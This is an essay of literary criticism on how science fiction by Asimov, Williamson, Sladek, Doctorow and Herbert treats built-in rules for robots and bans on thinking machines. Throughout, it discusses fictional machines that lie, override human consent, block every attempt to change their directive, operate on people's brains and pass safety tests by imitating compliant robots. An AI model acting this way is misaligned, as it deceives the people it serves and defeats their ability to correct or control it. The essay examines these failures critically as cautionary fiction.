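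Calvin is content with the outcome. She tells Byerley that humanity never really controlled its own future, which always depended on economic forces and competition for resources. The Machines, she says, can at least manage those without wars. Her point about the past is fair, but nobody was steering those forces, and people could change their minds about how to respond to them, whereas the Machines have a plan and work against anyone who might interrupt it.

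In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Susan Calvin describes the Machines that manage the world economy as extending the First Law from individuals to humanity. Asimov returned to the idea 35 years later in *Robots and Empire*, where the robot Daneel Olivaw names it the Zeroth Law. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. Because it ranks above the other three laws, a robot may hurt or kill a person to protect humanity.

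Asimov had joked about this possibility long before. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), the detective Elijah Baley remarks sourly that a robot won't hurt anyone unless it can prove the harm is for the person's ultimate good. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation changed the line so that the harm would benefit humanity in general, which brought the joke closer to what Calvin had described in 1950.

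Daneel and another robot, Giskard Reventlov, reason their way to the Zeroth Law without an engineer installing it. They notice that people can change what the Laws mean by changing a robot's definitions, as the Solarians did, and wonder whether robots might do the same. A human roboticist objects that anyone can point to an injured person, but nobody can point to humanity. The robots answer that Giskard, who can read minds, can detect the hum of all human minds together. This would show that humanity exists, but it doesn't help much to determine what would injure it. Giskard later acts on the Zeroth Law, and his doubt about whether he has chosen rightly destroys his brain. Before that, he passes his telepathic powers to Daneel, who lives on for thousands of years. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the law never worked as they had hoped, saying, "In practice, we could never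 decide."

Giskard's collapse is a sort of safeguard, because a robot that breaks down when it is unsure can do only limited damage in the name of humanity. But Daneel, the robot that survives, has learned to live with the uncertainty.

### Earth, the company and the Spacer worlds

Legislation and business decisions also restrict Asimov's robots. Earth bans them in many of the early stories, so many of the plots take place on other planets or in space. The mining station in "Runaround" has six old robots from the time when the ban was still only a threat. Their makers had tried to prevent it by giving them "good, healthy slave complexes". These robots call everyone Master and won't move unless a person is riding on their shoulders. Powell guesses that the company was trying to sell the idea of safety, and Donovan observes that it didn't help. When Powell is dying in the sun, his old robot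 breaks the riding rule to come after him, apologising, and ignores his order to stop.

Earth's ban on robots seems to target the wrong machines. By the time of "The Evitable Conflict," people have handed the planet's economy to the Machines, which are far more powerful than any robot nurse. But the Machines don't walk around or look like people, so they apparently don't trigger the Frankenstein complex.

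Much of the practical control over robots belongs to their manufacturer, U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, which *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) calls the "strangest industrial giant in man's history". The company has a near monopoly, though a competitor called Consolidated appears in the story "Escape!". *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) points out that the company leases its robots rather than selling them, so it can withdraw every model within 25 years and is clearly liable when one goes wrong. This sensible arrangement may protect the public as much as the Laws do. It also means that people have to trust the company, which adjusts the Laws when a customer asks or when a robot is expensive.

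Thousands of years later, in *The Caves of Steel*, most people live on Earth, packed into enormous covered cities. They hate robots, largely because robots take their jobs. The Spacers, who descend from early colonists, live on thinly populated planets where robots do nearly all the work. When somebody murders a Spacer near New York, Baley has to investigate with Daneel, a robot who looks exactly like a man. Daneel is a conscientious detective, but his understanding has some odd gaps. He tells Baley that an unjust law is a contradiction in terms, and when Baley speaks of mercy and forgiveness, Daneel replies that he isn't acquainted with those words.

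*The Naked Sun* (1957) takes Baley to Solaria, where each of the twenty thousand people has about ten thousand robots. Solarians can hardly bear to be in a room together and usually meet by projected image. Their robots are so specialised that a person who insists on doing a robot's job causes it something like pain. After the murder Baley has come to investigate, the household robots clean up the evidence because nobody told them to leave it alone.

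Baley accuses the roboticists of leaving some words out of the First Law. A robot can only avoid harm that it knows about, so the law ought to say that a robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being. A murderer can therefore divide the work between two robots, so that one puts a chemical in a glass of milk and the other, knowing nothing about it, serves the milk. Baley also imagines a warship with a positronic brain and no crew. Its brain could easily assume that every other ship was empty too, and the First Law would then not stop it from destroying crowded ones. The risk exists wherever there are robots, but it is greatest on Solaria, where robots handle almost everything and people rarely see what they are doing.

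People on crowded Earth keep their jobs but still face hardship, while the Spacers live long, comfortable lives. In the later novels the Spacers stagnate because their robots guard them so well that they lose the habit of taking risks or inventing things. This is probably the worst harm that robots do anywhere in the series, and it happens without any faulty definition or tampering. Jack Williamson had already written a nightmarish story about over-protective robots in 1947, though Asimov's version is gentler and takes centuries. By the period of the *Foundation* novels, robots have disappeared from public view, and Daneel is guiding history in secret.

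### Could the Laws work?

Clarke reads Asimov's robot stories as a long thought experiment in engineering. In his view, Asimov set out to show that a set of rules could reliably control robots but ended up showing that it couldn't.

The stories in the collection show ways in which the Laws might fail, but not how often they would, because Asimov was looking for trouble. No magazine would have bought a story in which Speedy fetched the selenium without difficulty. In a passage that Clarke quotes, Asimov said that the Laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply new plots, and that he was always relieved to find another angle in their 61 words.

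Some of Clarke's arguments don't rely on the plots, however. He observes that a robot can hardly do anything useful without some risk to somebody, so it must constantly judge how much risk is acceptable. In "Robbie" the robot snatches the little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. This was right, but a robot that took the First Law literally might have hesitated. The robots in these stories apply the rules themselves, and rules that need this much judgement can only be as good as the robots' judgement.

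Clarke also tries to write down everything that is implicit in the stories. He adds a law that no robot may act unless it is subject to the Laws, and another that no robot may help to build one that isn't. He includes a chain of command for robots that supervise other robots, and a standing duty for every robot to do its job. His list is much longer than Asimov's but still has gaps. A burglar could order a robot guard to do nothing until it hears its name, and Asimov never made clear whether the First Law stays active while a robot waits. If it doesn't, the guard is useless. Clarke also worries that makers who build today's values into every robot may leave their descendants unable to remove them.

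He does admire the Second Law for giving a robot's owner no more authority than anyone else. He calls this egalitarian and contrasts it with ordinary computer systems, whose designers serve whoever is paying. But a robot that obeys everybody also obeys thugs, and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson begins her criticism with this problem in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, which she presented in 2005 and published in a journal version in 2008.

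Her main example comes from "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Andrew, a household robot with a gift for carving wood, earns money, wins his freedom in court and starts to wear clothes, but he still has the Three Laws in his brain. On his way to the library, he meets bullies who order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey, and the First prevents him from fighting back. A member of the family he used to serve arrives just in time.

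Anderson argues that the Laws are a bad basis for machine ethics whether or not robots matter morally. She reviews the qualities that philosophers have thought a being needs to have rights, such as the ability to suffer, self-awareness and the capacity to want what the right protects, and finds that Andrew has most or all of them. If so, the Laws make him a slave. In case real robots have none of these qualities, or nobody can tell whether they do, she also draws on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who thought that animals have no rights but that people who are cruel to them become hard towards other people. The more a robot resembles a person, the more this applies, so rules that let people abuse robots are bad for people too.

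The first half of this argument is persuasive about Andrew, as Asimov plainly intended. He told Anderson that an editor had commissioned the story for a book marking the bicentennial of the United States, and she reads it as partly about American slavery. The Kantian half is weaker. It rests on a guess about psychology, and if the guess is right, it gives people a reason to behave better but doesn't show that the robot's rules should change. A legislature could instead make it a crime to order a robot to destroy itself.

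A more practical objection is that the Laws assume makers who want to install them. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer (1991) corrected readers who thought the Laws were guiding AI research. He has since argued that they are unlikely to, because the American military funds much of the work on robots and wants some of them to kill people, and because businesses generally resist safeguards. Asimov was only a little more hopeful. When people asked whether real robots would obey his Laws, he said the Laws were the only way for rational human beings to deal with robots, but sadly acknowledged that human beings are not always rational.

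Asimov's later stories explain that the Laws are part of the basic mathematical theory of the positronic brain, so nobody knows how to design a working brain without them. A roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* thinks it would take a century to develop the theory again from scratch. Vinge's argument that competition favours machines with fewer restraints therefore doesn't apply in Asimov's world, because nobody can build an unrestrained machine. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of the real world. The explanation also fits awkwardly with "Little Lost Robot", where the company removes half of the First Law on request.

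Asimov's best defence of the Laws, which he made in 1981, is that people already expect the same things of their tools. A knife should be safe to hold, should cut, and should last, and most people would rank those requirements in the same order as the Laws. He could have added that known rules make failures easier to understand. Powell can work out what is wrong with the robot Speedy only because he knows what it is trying to do.

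Unlike a knife, a robot has to work out what "safe" means. Robots are supposed to be unable to break the Laws, and most of those that escape human control never break them. Herbie, the Georges, the Machines and Daneel all think hard about what the Laws require, and each reaches a conclusion the engineers didn't foresee. Cleverer robots generally take this reasoning further. To prevent it, a manufacturer would have to build robots that couldn't reason about the purpose of their own rules. That would be a capability limit, which Asimov's Laws don't include.

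## Three replies to Asimov: Williamson, Sladek and Doctorow

When Asimov's robots cause trouble, they have usually interpreted their rules in a way nobody expected. Jack Williamson, John Sladek and Cory Doctorow kept the idea of a built-in rule but gave the trouble other causes. Williamson's robots follow their rule so thoroughly that they make everyone miserable. Sladek's narrator is a robot whose rule doesn't seem to exist. In Doctorow's story, the harm comes from the government that stops anyone from building a robot without the rule.

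### "With Folded Hands"

In July 1947 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands". Its main character, Underhill, sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. The androids are huge and stupid, and one clears the dinner table before anybody has eaten. Walking home one day, Underhill finds a new showroom run by small, graceful black robots called humanoids. They come from the distant planet Wing IV, and a single computer there controls them all. They follow one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

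Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two writers, points out that this rule covers the same basics as Asimov's Three Laws in far fewer words. The wording puts obedience before protection, but the humanoids rank protection higher, as Asimov's robots do. They differ in accepting almost no risk to people's bodies. They are as overprotective about everything as the robots in "Little Lost Robot" were about gamma rays, and no official can shorten their rule.

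The humanoids begin by asking permission, offering each household a free trial and inviting people to sign over their property in return for complete service. Underhill refuses to sign and orders a humanoid out of his house. It replies that his wife, Aurora, has accepted the trial and that only she can end it. Meanwhile nobody will buy an android, and his bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, calls in his loans. Humanoids soon replace the bank's staff and file to make him bankrupt. The case moves quickly because all the judges and lawyers now have humanoid assistants.

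Nearly everything people do carries some risk, so a robot that tolerates none has a reason to refuse nearly any order. The humanoids fit Underhill's bathroom with taps he can't work, in case somebody tries to drown himself. They take away Aurora's knives, needles and car, then her novels, which are about unhappy people in danger, and finally her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life. When Underhill sarcastically suggests stocking the game room with wooden blocks, a humanoid warns him about splinters and offers plastic ones. Aurora consented to let the humanoids in, but withdrawing her consent has no effect. When she asks in tears whether the family can ever get rid of them, a humanoid assures her that their function is to serve all men, forever.

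Underhill's daughter had dreamed of being a great musician, but she gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the humanoids that teach her, though nobody has forbidden her to play. A tighter limit on the humanoids' autonomy would let Aurora use her kitchen again, but it would not help the girl, who is discouraged by how capable they are.

### Why nobody can cancel the order

In Williamson's story, Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, reveals that he invented the humanoids. Sledge had discovered the physics behind a weapon that ruined Wing IV. He lost his faith in people and decided to build machines "able to save men from themselves". Politicians and military adventurers wanted unrestricted robots to loot other planets, so Sledge fled to an empty island and designed the central computer to protect the Directive from all human interference. He also exempted himself,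 so the humanoids may not touch, help or hinder him unless he asks.

Years later a man broke into Sledge's office to kill him. The humanoids explained that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy, and they promptly operated on the intruder. Sledge toured the planet and found its people idle and without hope, so he tried to rewrite the Directive. The humanoids overpowered him and exiled him.

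Ordinary people can't dismiss the humanoids, because the humanoids expect them to come to harm if left alone. Sledge can't change the rule, because the computer treats any attempt to do so as a danger to the people it guards. Discontent can't build up either, because the humanoids treat unhappiness as an illness and use surgery to make people happy, so a government that surveyed satisfaction under the Directive would find fewer problems every year.

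With Underhill's help, Sledge builds a device to set off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV, more than a hundred light-years away. The humanoids have known about it all along and have already shielded their computer. They let him finish because they want fusion for their own power plants. When the attack fails, a humanoid tells Sledge that his exemption is "subordinate to the Prime Directive", and he collapses. The humanoid then stands still, because Sledge no longer threatens the Directive and his exemption again forbids it to help him. He has to give up the exemption to get medical care.

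The next day he is in hospital with a bandaged head, cheerfully admiring whoever designed the humanoids. One of them says that it has removed a brain tumour that caused delusions. Underhill knows this is a lie. Terrified, he insists that he is perfectly happy too and won't need an operation.

Moskowitz (1965) reprinted the story alongside Asimov's "Liar!" in *Doorway Into Time*. Like Herbie, the robot in "Liar!", the humanoids count unhappiness as harm and have learned to lie. But they can remove a person's reasons for being unhappy, along with the associated memories, so they never face the dilemma that destroyed Herbie.

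Sledge had a decent reason for locking the rule, given who wanted to change it. His mistake was to lock it before he knew what it would do. He spent years beside the computer without visiting the people it served. A trial in one town would probably have shown him the effect, since Two Rivers becomes miserable quite fast. But a trial only helps if somebody can stop it, and a warlord could have bribed or threatened that person. Williamson doesn't suggest a way around this.

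### What Williamson meant, and how the novel ends

Stoddard, in an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, uses the story to illustrate how science fiction writers comment on one another's work. Williamson's own account of its origins doesn't mention Asimov's Laws. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-meant inventions could end in disaster. It grew out of an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive heat, gravity and radiation that would hurt a human. He stated the theme in his notes as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

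Much later Williamson noticed a more personal source. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was so afraid of scorpions and mountain lions that she kept him in a crib for too long. He came to believe this gave him a deep distrust of "benevolent protection". In 1983 he told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the humanoids were also a metaphor for a society that increasingly limits individual freedom as it mechanises. This may explain why the family scenes are so convincing while the physics is nonsense. A story that draws its force from the author's childhood isn't much evidence of how robots would behave, but the argument about locking in a rule too early doesn't depend on where the feeling came from.

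*The Humanoids*, published as a book in 1949, takes place about 90 years later. Williamson's editor, John W. Campbell, had asked for a sequel. Campbell had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on psychic powers at Duke University, so he suggested that people might use such powers against the humanoids. In the novel, an engineer named Forester joins a small band of psychics who plan to reach Wing IV and amend the Directive. People who remain unhappy now receive euphoride, a drug that returns them to a childlike state of mind.

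According to a review from the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007), the rebels' amendment would forbid the humanoids to serve or defend anyone except at that person's command, or to restrain anyone against their will. Under this rule, Aurora could have had her kitchen back, but a humanoid could not have restrained a murderer, even if the victim begged it to, though Sledge had built the humanoids to end war and crime. The amendment would also have to rank above the rest of the Directive, since Sledge's exemption, which had promised one man much the same freedom, failed because it ranked below the Directive.

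Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson* records that the revolt fails and Forester ends up thinking well of the humanoids. Reviewers have disagreed about this ending. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* found the novel more hopeful than the novelette, but Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson* called the ending "ambivalently downbeat" and noted that it includes a case for the humanoids. Williamson had intended a tragedy. He told McCaffery that the humanoids were to acquire psychic powers and brainwash everyone, and that readers would see the result through the eyes of people who wrongly believed they were happy. He recalled that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and no two read the ending the same way. He thought the novelette had made the point better, and he tried a different outcome in a 1980 sequel.

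The confusion is understandable because the novel stays with Forester, who would feel equally content whether the humanoids had persuaded him or altered him. In "With Folded Hands", by contrast, the reader knows what Sledge was like before the operation, and Underhill is there to notice the change. Williamson's intention and the humanoids' record with Sledge both favour the darker reading, that they altered Forester, but his contentment can't confirm it.

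### *Tik-Tok*

John Sladek's satirical novel *Tik-Tok* (1983) is the memoir of a robot who works as a servant and house painter for a suburban American family. People own robots and trust the "asimov circuits" in the robots' brains to stop them from hurting anyone. In a reader's review, Grayman14 (2015) notes that the book's opening words, "As I move", contain a pun on Asimov's name.

Tik-Tok finds that he can do as he likes. He sets out to commit every sort of crime the circuits are supposed to prevent, and tries to kill as many people as he can. In public he stays mild-mannered, becomes known as an artist and sympathises with the movement for robot rights. According to reader reviews on Goodreads, he goes into politics and becomes the first robot candidate for Vice President of the United States.

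Tik-Tok's freedom has two explanations. One of the Goodreads reviewers thinks his circuits have failed. According to Grayman14, Tik-Tok himself decides that the circuits are a delusion, designed to make robots believe they must do no harm. A failed part would leave the manufacturer with one faulty robot to find. But if Tik-Tok is right, only a belief restrains the country's other robots, and his memoir could free any that read it.

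His owners couldn't have told these situations apart by watching robots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start out 90% sure that the circuits work, and that working circuits prevent all harm. If the circuits don't exist, there might still be a 95% chance that a year passes without anyone blaming a robot for a crime, since most robots believe in the circuits and the police don't suspect robots. After one quiet year, people should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 90.5%, sure that the circuits work. Ten quiet years would bring them to about 94%. If they instead staged a single test that a robot without circuits had an even chance of failing, and the robot passed, their confidence would rise from 90% to about 95%, slightly more than after ten quiet years.

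Even that assumes the robot doesn't know about the test. In "Little Lost Robot", the altered robot passed the first test by copying the others, and Tik-Tok is at least as good an actor. He in effect carries out the missing tests himself by committing a series of crimes, but doesn't reveal the results until he writes his memoir.

The owners also have little reason to check the circuits. They want to own beings that can think and to treat them however they please, and believing in the circuits lets them do so without fear that the robots will hit back. The belief also protects Tik-Tok, because a robot is the last suspect anyone considers. An untested safeguard can therefore be worse than none, since people who knew they had no protection would at least take precautions.

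Sladek was writing black comedy, and one murderous robot doesn't show how often a real safeguard would fail. But his point about evidence also applies to ordinary equipment, since a fire alarm that has never gone off may be working or may have no battery.

### Doctorow's "I, Robot"

Asimov could assume that every robot had the Laws, because in his world nobody knew how to make a working brain without them. Cory Doctorow's "I, Robot" (2005) drops that assumption. The story is set in a future Toronto, part of a state called the United North American Trading Sphere. Only one company may make robots there, and any robot without the Three Laws is illegal. A rival power, Eurasia, has no such restriction.

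In 2004 the novelist Ray Bradbury complained that the film-maker Michael Moore had borrowed the title of *Fahrenheit 451*. Doctorow responded with a plan to reuse the titles of famous science fiction stories and "pick apart the totalitarian assumptions" behind some of them, according to a statement quoted in Wikiwand's *I, Robot (Cory Doctorow)*. In his introduction to "I, Robot" in *Overclocked*, Doctorow (2007) called the story an allegory about digital rights management, the software locks meant to stop people from copying music and films. On the page for the story's first podcast, *i robot part 01* (2006), he compared its world to one of universal "Broadcast Flags". The broadcast flag was an American rule that would have made every new digital television receiver obey a signal restricting copying. A court struck it down in May 2005.

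A built-in rule binds only the machines that contain it. If people can build a brain without the Laws, a state that wants every robot to have them must restrict people as well as machines. It has to control who makes robots, search for smuggled ones and watch anyone with the skill to alter them.

Doctorow's detective, Arturo Icaza de Arana-Goldberg, has a Regional Manager for Social Harmony among his superiors. His twelve-year-old daughter, Ada, skips school. He is too busy to spy on her, so he sends a robot to follow her, but something mysteriously disables it, as Tangent Online's *Infinite Matrix, February 15, 2005* recounts. The Three Laws don't prevent a robot from trailing a child and reporting to the police, and the First Law's clause about inaction might even encourage it. People in this state are fairly safe from being hit by a robot, but the Laws don't protect them from whoever gives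 the robots their orders.

The monopoly also holds back technology. A company with no legal competitors has little reason to improve its robots, and an outsider with a better design can't build or sell it. Eurasia's engineers are free to try other designs, and they have pulled ahead. Ada's mother, a brilliant robot designer, has defected to join them. The people most able to improve the permitted robots have the most to gain by leaving, and each departure widens the gap. This makes foreign robots more tempting to smuggle and gives the police more to search for.

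The comparison with copying is weak in one important respect. If someone evades a software lock, a film company loses a sale, but if someone builds a robot without the First Law, the robot might kill people. Doctorow makes unrestricted Eurasia look attractive, but if its robots had murdered half its citizens, the North American mandate would look wise, even though enforcing it would do the same harm. Doctorow makes a persuasive case that such a mandate does a lot of harm, but an allegory about copyright can't show whether the forbidden robots are dangerous enough to justify it.

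The monopoly isn't inevitable either. Governments require brakes on cars without giving one company the right to make cars. This works because inspectors can test brakes and few drivers want to remove them. A rule inside a robot's brain is harder to inspect, and many people might want to remove it, including thieves, soldiers and owners whose robots refuse their orders. So a government would probably have to intrude more to enforce the First Law than to enforce brakes, though perhaps much less than the one in Doctorow's story does.

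### Repairs that conflict

Each story suggests a fairly obvious repair, but making it tends to bring on a problem from one of the others.

| Story | Obvious repair | What could then go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Let somebody change the rule | Whoever can change it controls every robot, as the state and its favoured company do in Doctorow's story |
| *Tik-Tok* | Inspect every brain and ban those that fail | Inspectors need power over everyone who owns or builds a robot, which also leads towards Doctorow's police state |
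| Doctorow's "I, Robot" | Let anyone build robots | Buyers have only the maker's word that the rule is there, as in *Tik-Tok* |

Sledge didn't trust the politicians and soldiers with the power to change the Directive, and by then he didn't trust people in general, so he arranged for nobody to have it. A less drastic arrangement might have required several independent groups to agree on any change, and included more than one manufacturer and tests that outsiders could repeat. It would have been slow, and a determined army could still have seized the computer, but the people of Two Rivers would have had somebody to complain to. None of the three writers tries such an arrangement.

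## Dune: a religious ban and the people who replace computers

A built-in rule needs somebody to check it, and in *Tik-Tok* nobody did. The people of Frank Herbert's *Dune* have no machine brains to check because their ancestors got rid of computers. They cross the galaxy in enormous ships without computers or even pocket calculators. When the novel opens, they have lived this way for about ten thousand years, at least twenty times as long as the ban in *Erewhon* lasted.

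### What Herbert wrote about the Jihad

Herbert gave few details of how the machines disappeared. Blank's *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI* quotes the short entry in *Dune*'s glossary on the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that ran from 201 to 108 B.G. The abbreviation means "Before Guild", as Inverse's *Robots Don't Do Spice* explains, and the Guild runs space travel. The novel takes place in 10191 A.G., or "After Guild", about 10,300 years after the 93-year Jihad ended.

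The crusade's chief commandment survives in the Orange Catholic Bible, the empire's main scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." In an early scene, the Reverend Mother Gaius Helen Mohiam, a senior member of the secretive Bene Gesserit sisterhood, explains the ban to Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old heir to a noble house, whom she has come to test. She says men once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this only let "other men with machines" enslave them. She adds that the revolt took away "a crutch" and forced human minds to develop. According to another passage in *Dune notes*, an online collection of Herbert's remarks on the subject, two generations of chaos produced a new principle, "Man may not be replaced."

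Mohiam blames people who owned machines and doesn't mention a robot hurting anyone.

The commandment allows the empire aircraft, lasers and force fields because none of these resembles a mind. Somebody still has to decide which devices do, and *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (DiTommaso, 1992) mentions an index of acceptable machines. One murder attempt in the novel suggests where the limit lies. The weapon is a hunter-seeker, a floating needle that kills by burrowing into the body. It can't find its own victim, so a man has himself sealed inside a wall of the Atreides palace to steer it towards Paul.

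Herbert wrote even less about enforcement. The penalty for making a thinking machine is death, but no police force searches for such machines, and the ban seems to rest on religious feeling. The Guild and the Bene Gesserit encouraged that feeling. According to an appendix to *Dune*, they promoted the Orange Catholic Bible and protected the theologians who compiled it, although the Guild's own members were atheists. Both organisations sold skills that a computer might have replaced, so the ban protected them from competition.

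*Dune notes* asks why the Bene Gesserit obey the ban so faithfully when they invent religions to manipulate other people, and the only explanation it suggests is an irrational habit left over from the Jihad. Self-interest explains at least part of it, because the sisters depend on their trained minds and wouldn't want anyone to be able to buy a machine that could do the same work. But self-interest doesn't explain why they don't secretly keep a few computers for themselves, so some of them probably believe in the commandment.

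### Mentats and the Bene Gesserit

The most direct substitutes for computers are the Mentats, whom Herbert's glossary describes as "human computers". They memorise vast amounts of data and work out how likely events are. According to Looper's *Mentats Explained*, they also drink sapho juice, an addictive stimulant that stains their lips. The great noble families employ them as strategists. Thufir Hawat serves the Atreides, and Piter de Vries serves their enemies, the Harkonnens.

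Piter, a Mentat, scornfully tells his master, Baron Harkonnen, that the Baron "could outperform those machines", meaning the computers used before the Jihad. Piter has an obvious motive for saying this, and after ten thousand years nobody has a computer to test the claim against. Readers also have reason to doubt it, because nobody has ever trained a person to do what Mentats do. A real country that copied the ban would therefore lose its computers and gain very little in return.

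The Bene Gesserit replace instruments more than computers. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* (1981), a critical study, contrasts them with a feverish patient who trusts a thermometer over his own discomfort. Members learn to control their own nerves, read a person's intentions from tiny movements, and force people to obey by speaking in the right tone. The Bene Gesserit place members in noble houses as wives, concubines and advisers, and one tells the Emperor whether his visitors are lying.

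Their larger project is to breed a man called the Kwisatz Haderach, and they have secretly arranged marriages for many generations to do it. An appendix to the novel describes him as a super-Mentat with some power to see the future. In The Augustry's transcript, *Frank Herbert 1969 Willis E. McNelly DUNE Tape Interview*, Herbert says of their purpose that "the name of the game is power". They stay in the background because they want someone else to wield power under their control, which he calls a safety device.

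The Bene Gesserit's plan to produce a superhuman they can control, the Kwisatz Haderach, fails. Paul's mother disobeys their order to have a daughter, and Paul turns out to be the Kwisatz Haderach, a generation early and outside their control. He becomes emperor, and the holy war his followers fight in his name kills sixty-one billion people. The Bene Gesserit had respected the ban on superhuman machines, but it doesn't apply to Paul because he is a person.

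People also have their own purposes, which makes them awkward replacements for tools. In *Children of Dune* (1976), Paul's sister Alia rules the empire and no longer trusts Duncan Idaho, her husband and Mentat. She wishes she had "a compliant machine" instead, because she thinks nobody could ever distrust one.

### Why every ship needs spice

According to one of the appendices, space travel was slow and uncertain before the Guild. The Guild's ships travel too fast for a pilot to avoid hazards by watching for them. Because it has no computers to plot a course, the Guild trains its Navigators in higher mathematics and gives them large doses of melange, a drug known as the spice. The drug lets them see a little way into the future, so they can choose a safe route.

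Melange comes only from the desert planet Arrakis, and at the time of *Dune* nobody can make it artificially. Anyone with factories and engineers could presumably have built a navigation computer. By forbidding computers, the empire made all its trade and travel depend on melange from a single planet.

The Guild then used its monopoly on travel to take over most interstellar banking. DiTommaso notes that a bargain between the Guild and the Bene Gesserit had put Emperor Shaddam IV on the throne, on condition that he maintained the spice supply and left the breeding programme alone. But the Guild never dared to seize Arrakis, and in Paul's view it had become "a parasite" that helped each ruling house in turn and hoped another would follow. At the end of the novel, Paul's desert fighters control Arrakis, and he threatens to destroy the spice for good. The Guild can't risk this because its Navigators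 would be blind without the drug, so it makes the Emperor give up the throne.

O'Reilly points to a small scene just before this. Two Navigators tell the Emperor that their visions don't show how the battle will go, and one assumes that Paul can't know either. The Emperor wonders whether they have relied on foresight for so long that they can no longer use their eyes and their reason. His worry is very close to Mohiam's complaint about computers, the crutch that the Jihad took away and the Navigators replaced with foresight.

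The Guild's control of travel is incomplete, since smugglers also operate between the stars. DiTommaso asks how they can do so if only the Guild can navigate safely, a question Herbert never answers.

### Why the empire is feudal

The empire has an emperor, hereditary dukes and barons, and a rigid class system called the faufreluches. The glossary gives the system's motto as "a place for every man and every man in his place". Several of the reasons for this hierarchy involve the people who replace computers.

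The ban on computers leaves ordinary people with no substitute for them. A factory can make a million computers from one design and sell them to shopkeepers, but a Mentat takes years to train and can only work in one place at a time, so a duke can afford one and a shopkeeper can't. The schools also keep their methods secret. DiTommaso points out that Hawat, whose profession is gathering and analysing information, has served the Atreides for three generations without suspecting what the Bene Gesserit can do. Moving elsewhere is difficult too, because the Guild sets the fares and a labourer on Arrakis would probably never earn enough to leave.

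Mohiam objected to the owners of thinking machines ruling everyone else. In her own world, the people who employ trained minds and those who control the spice hold power, and it isn't obvious that labourers are better off under them.

But the ban can't fully explain feudalism. DiTommaso notes that the Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses, already had a 2,000-year record of meetings soon after the Jihad, so some kind of aristocracy existed long before it. Force fields also help keep the nobles in power. They stop bullets, and a laser that hits one can cause an enormous explosion, so battles depend on soldiers with blades, whom only rich families can train. In a passage DiTommaso quotes, O'Reilly says Herbert also thought feudalism was a natural condition, because most people will give up responsibility for their own decisions and follow a leader. If he was right, people were still just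 as willing to let a duke decide for them after the Jihad stopped them from leaving decisions to machines. The ban more likely preserved the old aristocracy than created it, by blocking inventions that might have upset it.

### Ix and the Tleilaxu

Some planets never fully accepted the ban. The glossary refers to a study of how two of them, Ix and Richese, escaped the Jihad's more severe effects. Ix later makes its living by selling advanced devices that are illegal or barely legal, and its customers include people who should be stopping the trade. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Paul's son Leto II has ruled for 3,500 years as a tyrant with the body of a giant worm, and he records his journals on an Ixian device that prints his thoughts.

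The Bene Tleilax, or Tleilaxu, get around the commandment by engineering living bodies. They regrow dead people from their cells, breed shape-changing servants called Face Dancers, and sell "twisted" Mentats who have no moral restraints. Piter is one of these Mentats, and the Baron plans to order another from Tleilax when Piter dies. The commandment doesn't cover these products because none of them is a machine, but most people find them disgusting. The Tleilaxu rely on built-in loyalty to control the Face Dancers. By *Heretics of Dune* (1984), the newest ones can copy a person's memories as well as his face, and some copy so well that they come to believe they are the people they replaced, at which point the built-in loyalty no longer controls them.

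The ban finally gives way in navigation. As long as spice was plentiful, the Guild had no reason to risk using a forbidden machine. But Leto hoards the spice to keep everyone dependent on him, and his centuries of control make a replacement very valuable. Ix develops machines that can guide a ship without a Navigator, and by *Heretics of Dune* they are in wide use. One faction of the Guild even adopts them, under the euphemism "compilers". Nobody repeals the commandment, but traders get around it because the monopoly it created has made obeying it too expensive.

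Humanity can now spread far beyond the reach of any one ruler, which is what Leto wanted. But he also knew that Ix was trying to build hunter-seekers that could guide themselves without a hidden human operator. *Dune notes* quotes a vision in which Siona, a rebel descended from his family, sees the last human beings hiding in burrows while machines come to kill them. Leto believed this would happen unless people scattered too widely for anything to find them all and became invisible to anyone who could see the future. So Herbert did imagine machines exterminating humanity, but in a possible future rather than in the Jihad.

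### What the revolt was against

Readers have understood the Jihad in at least three ways, and each would call for a different remedy.

According to the first account, the revolt was against the people who owned the machines. Mohiam says this, and Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* follows her, describing a ruling class of technocrats who came to control every part of society. An article Herbert wrote for the *San Francisco Examiner* in 1968, three years after *Dune*, also supports this account. O'Reilly quotes the article, an imaginary history written as if in 2068. It describes a bloody revolt at the turn of the century, after somebody used stored computer data to persecute people with unpopular views. The rebels destroy most of the computers and erase the data.

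The second reading is that people revolted against their own dependence on machines. In *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto says the revolt targeted "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says people had set machines to take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood from which they make "living judgments". Leto carries the memories of his ancestors, so he has a better claim to know than most. In one memory, which *Dune notes* also quotes, a preacher tells a crowd that humans must set their own guidelines and should get rid of the things that "destroy us as humans".

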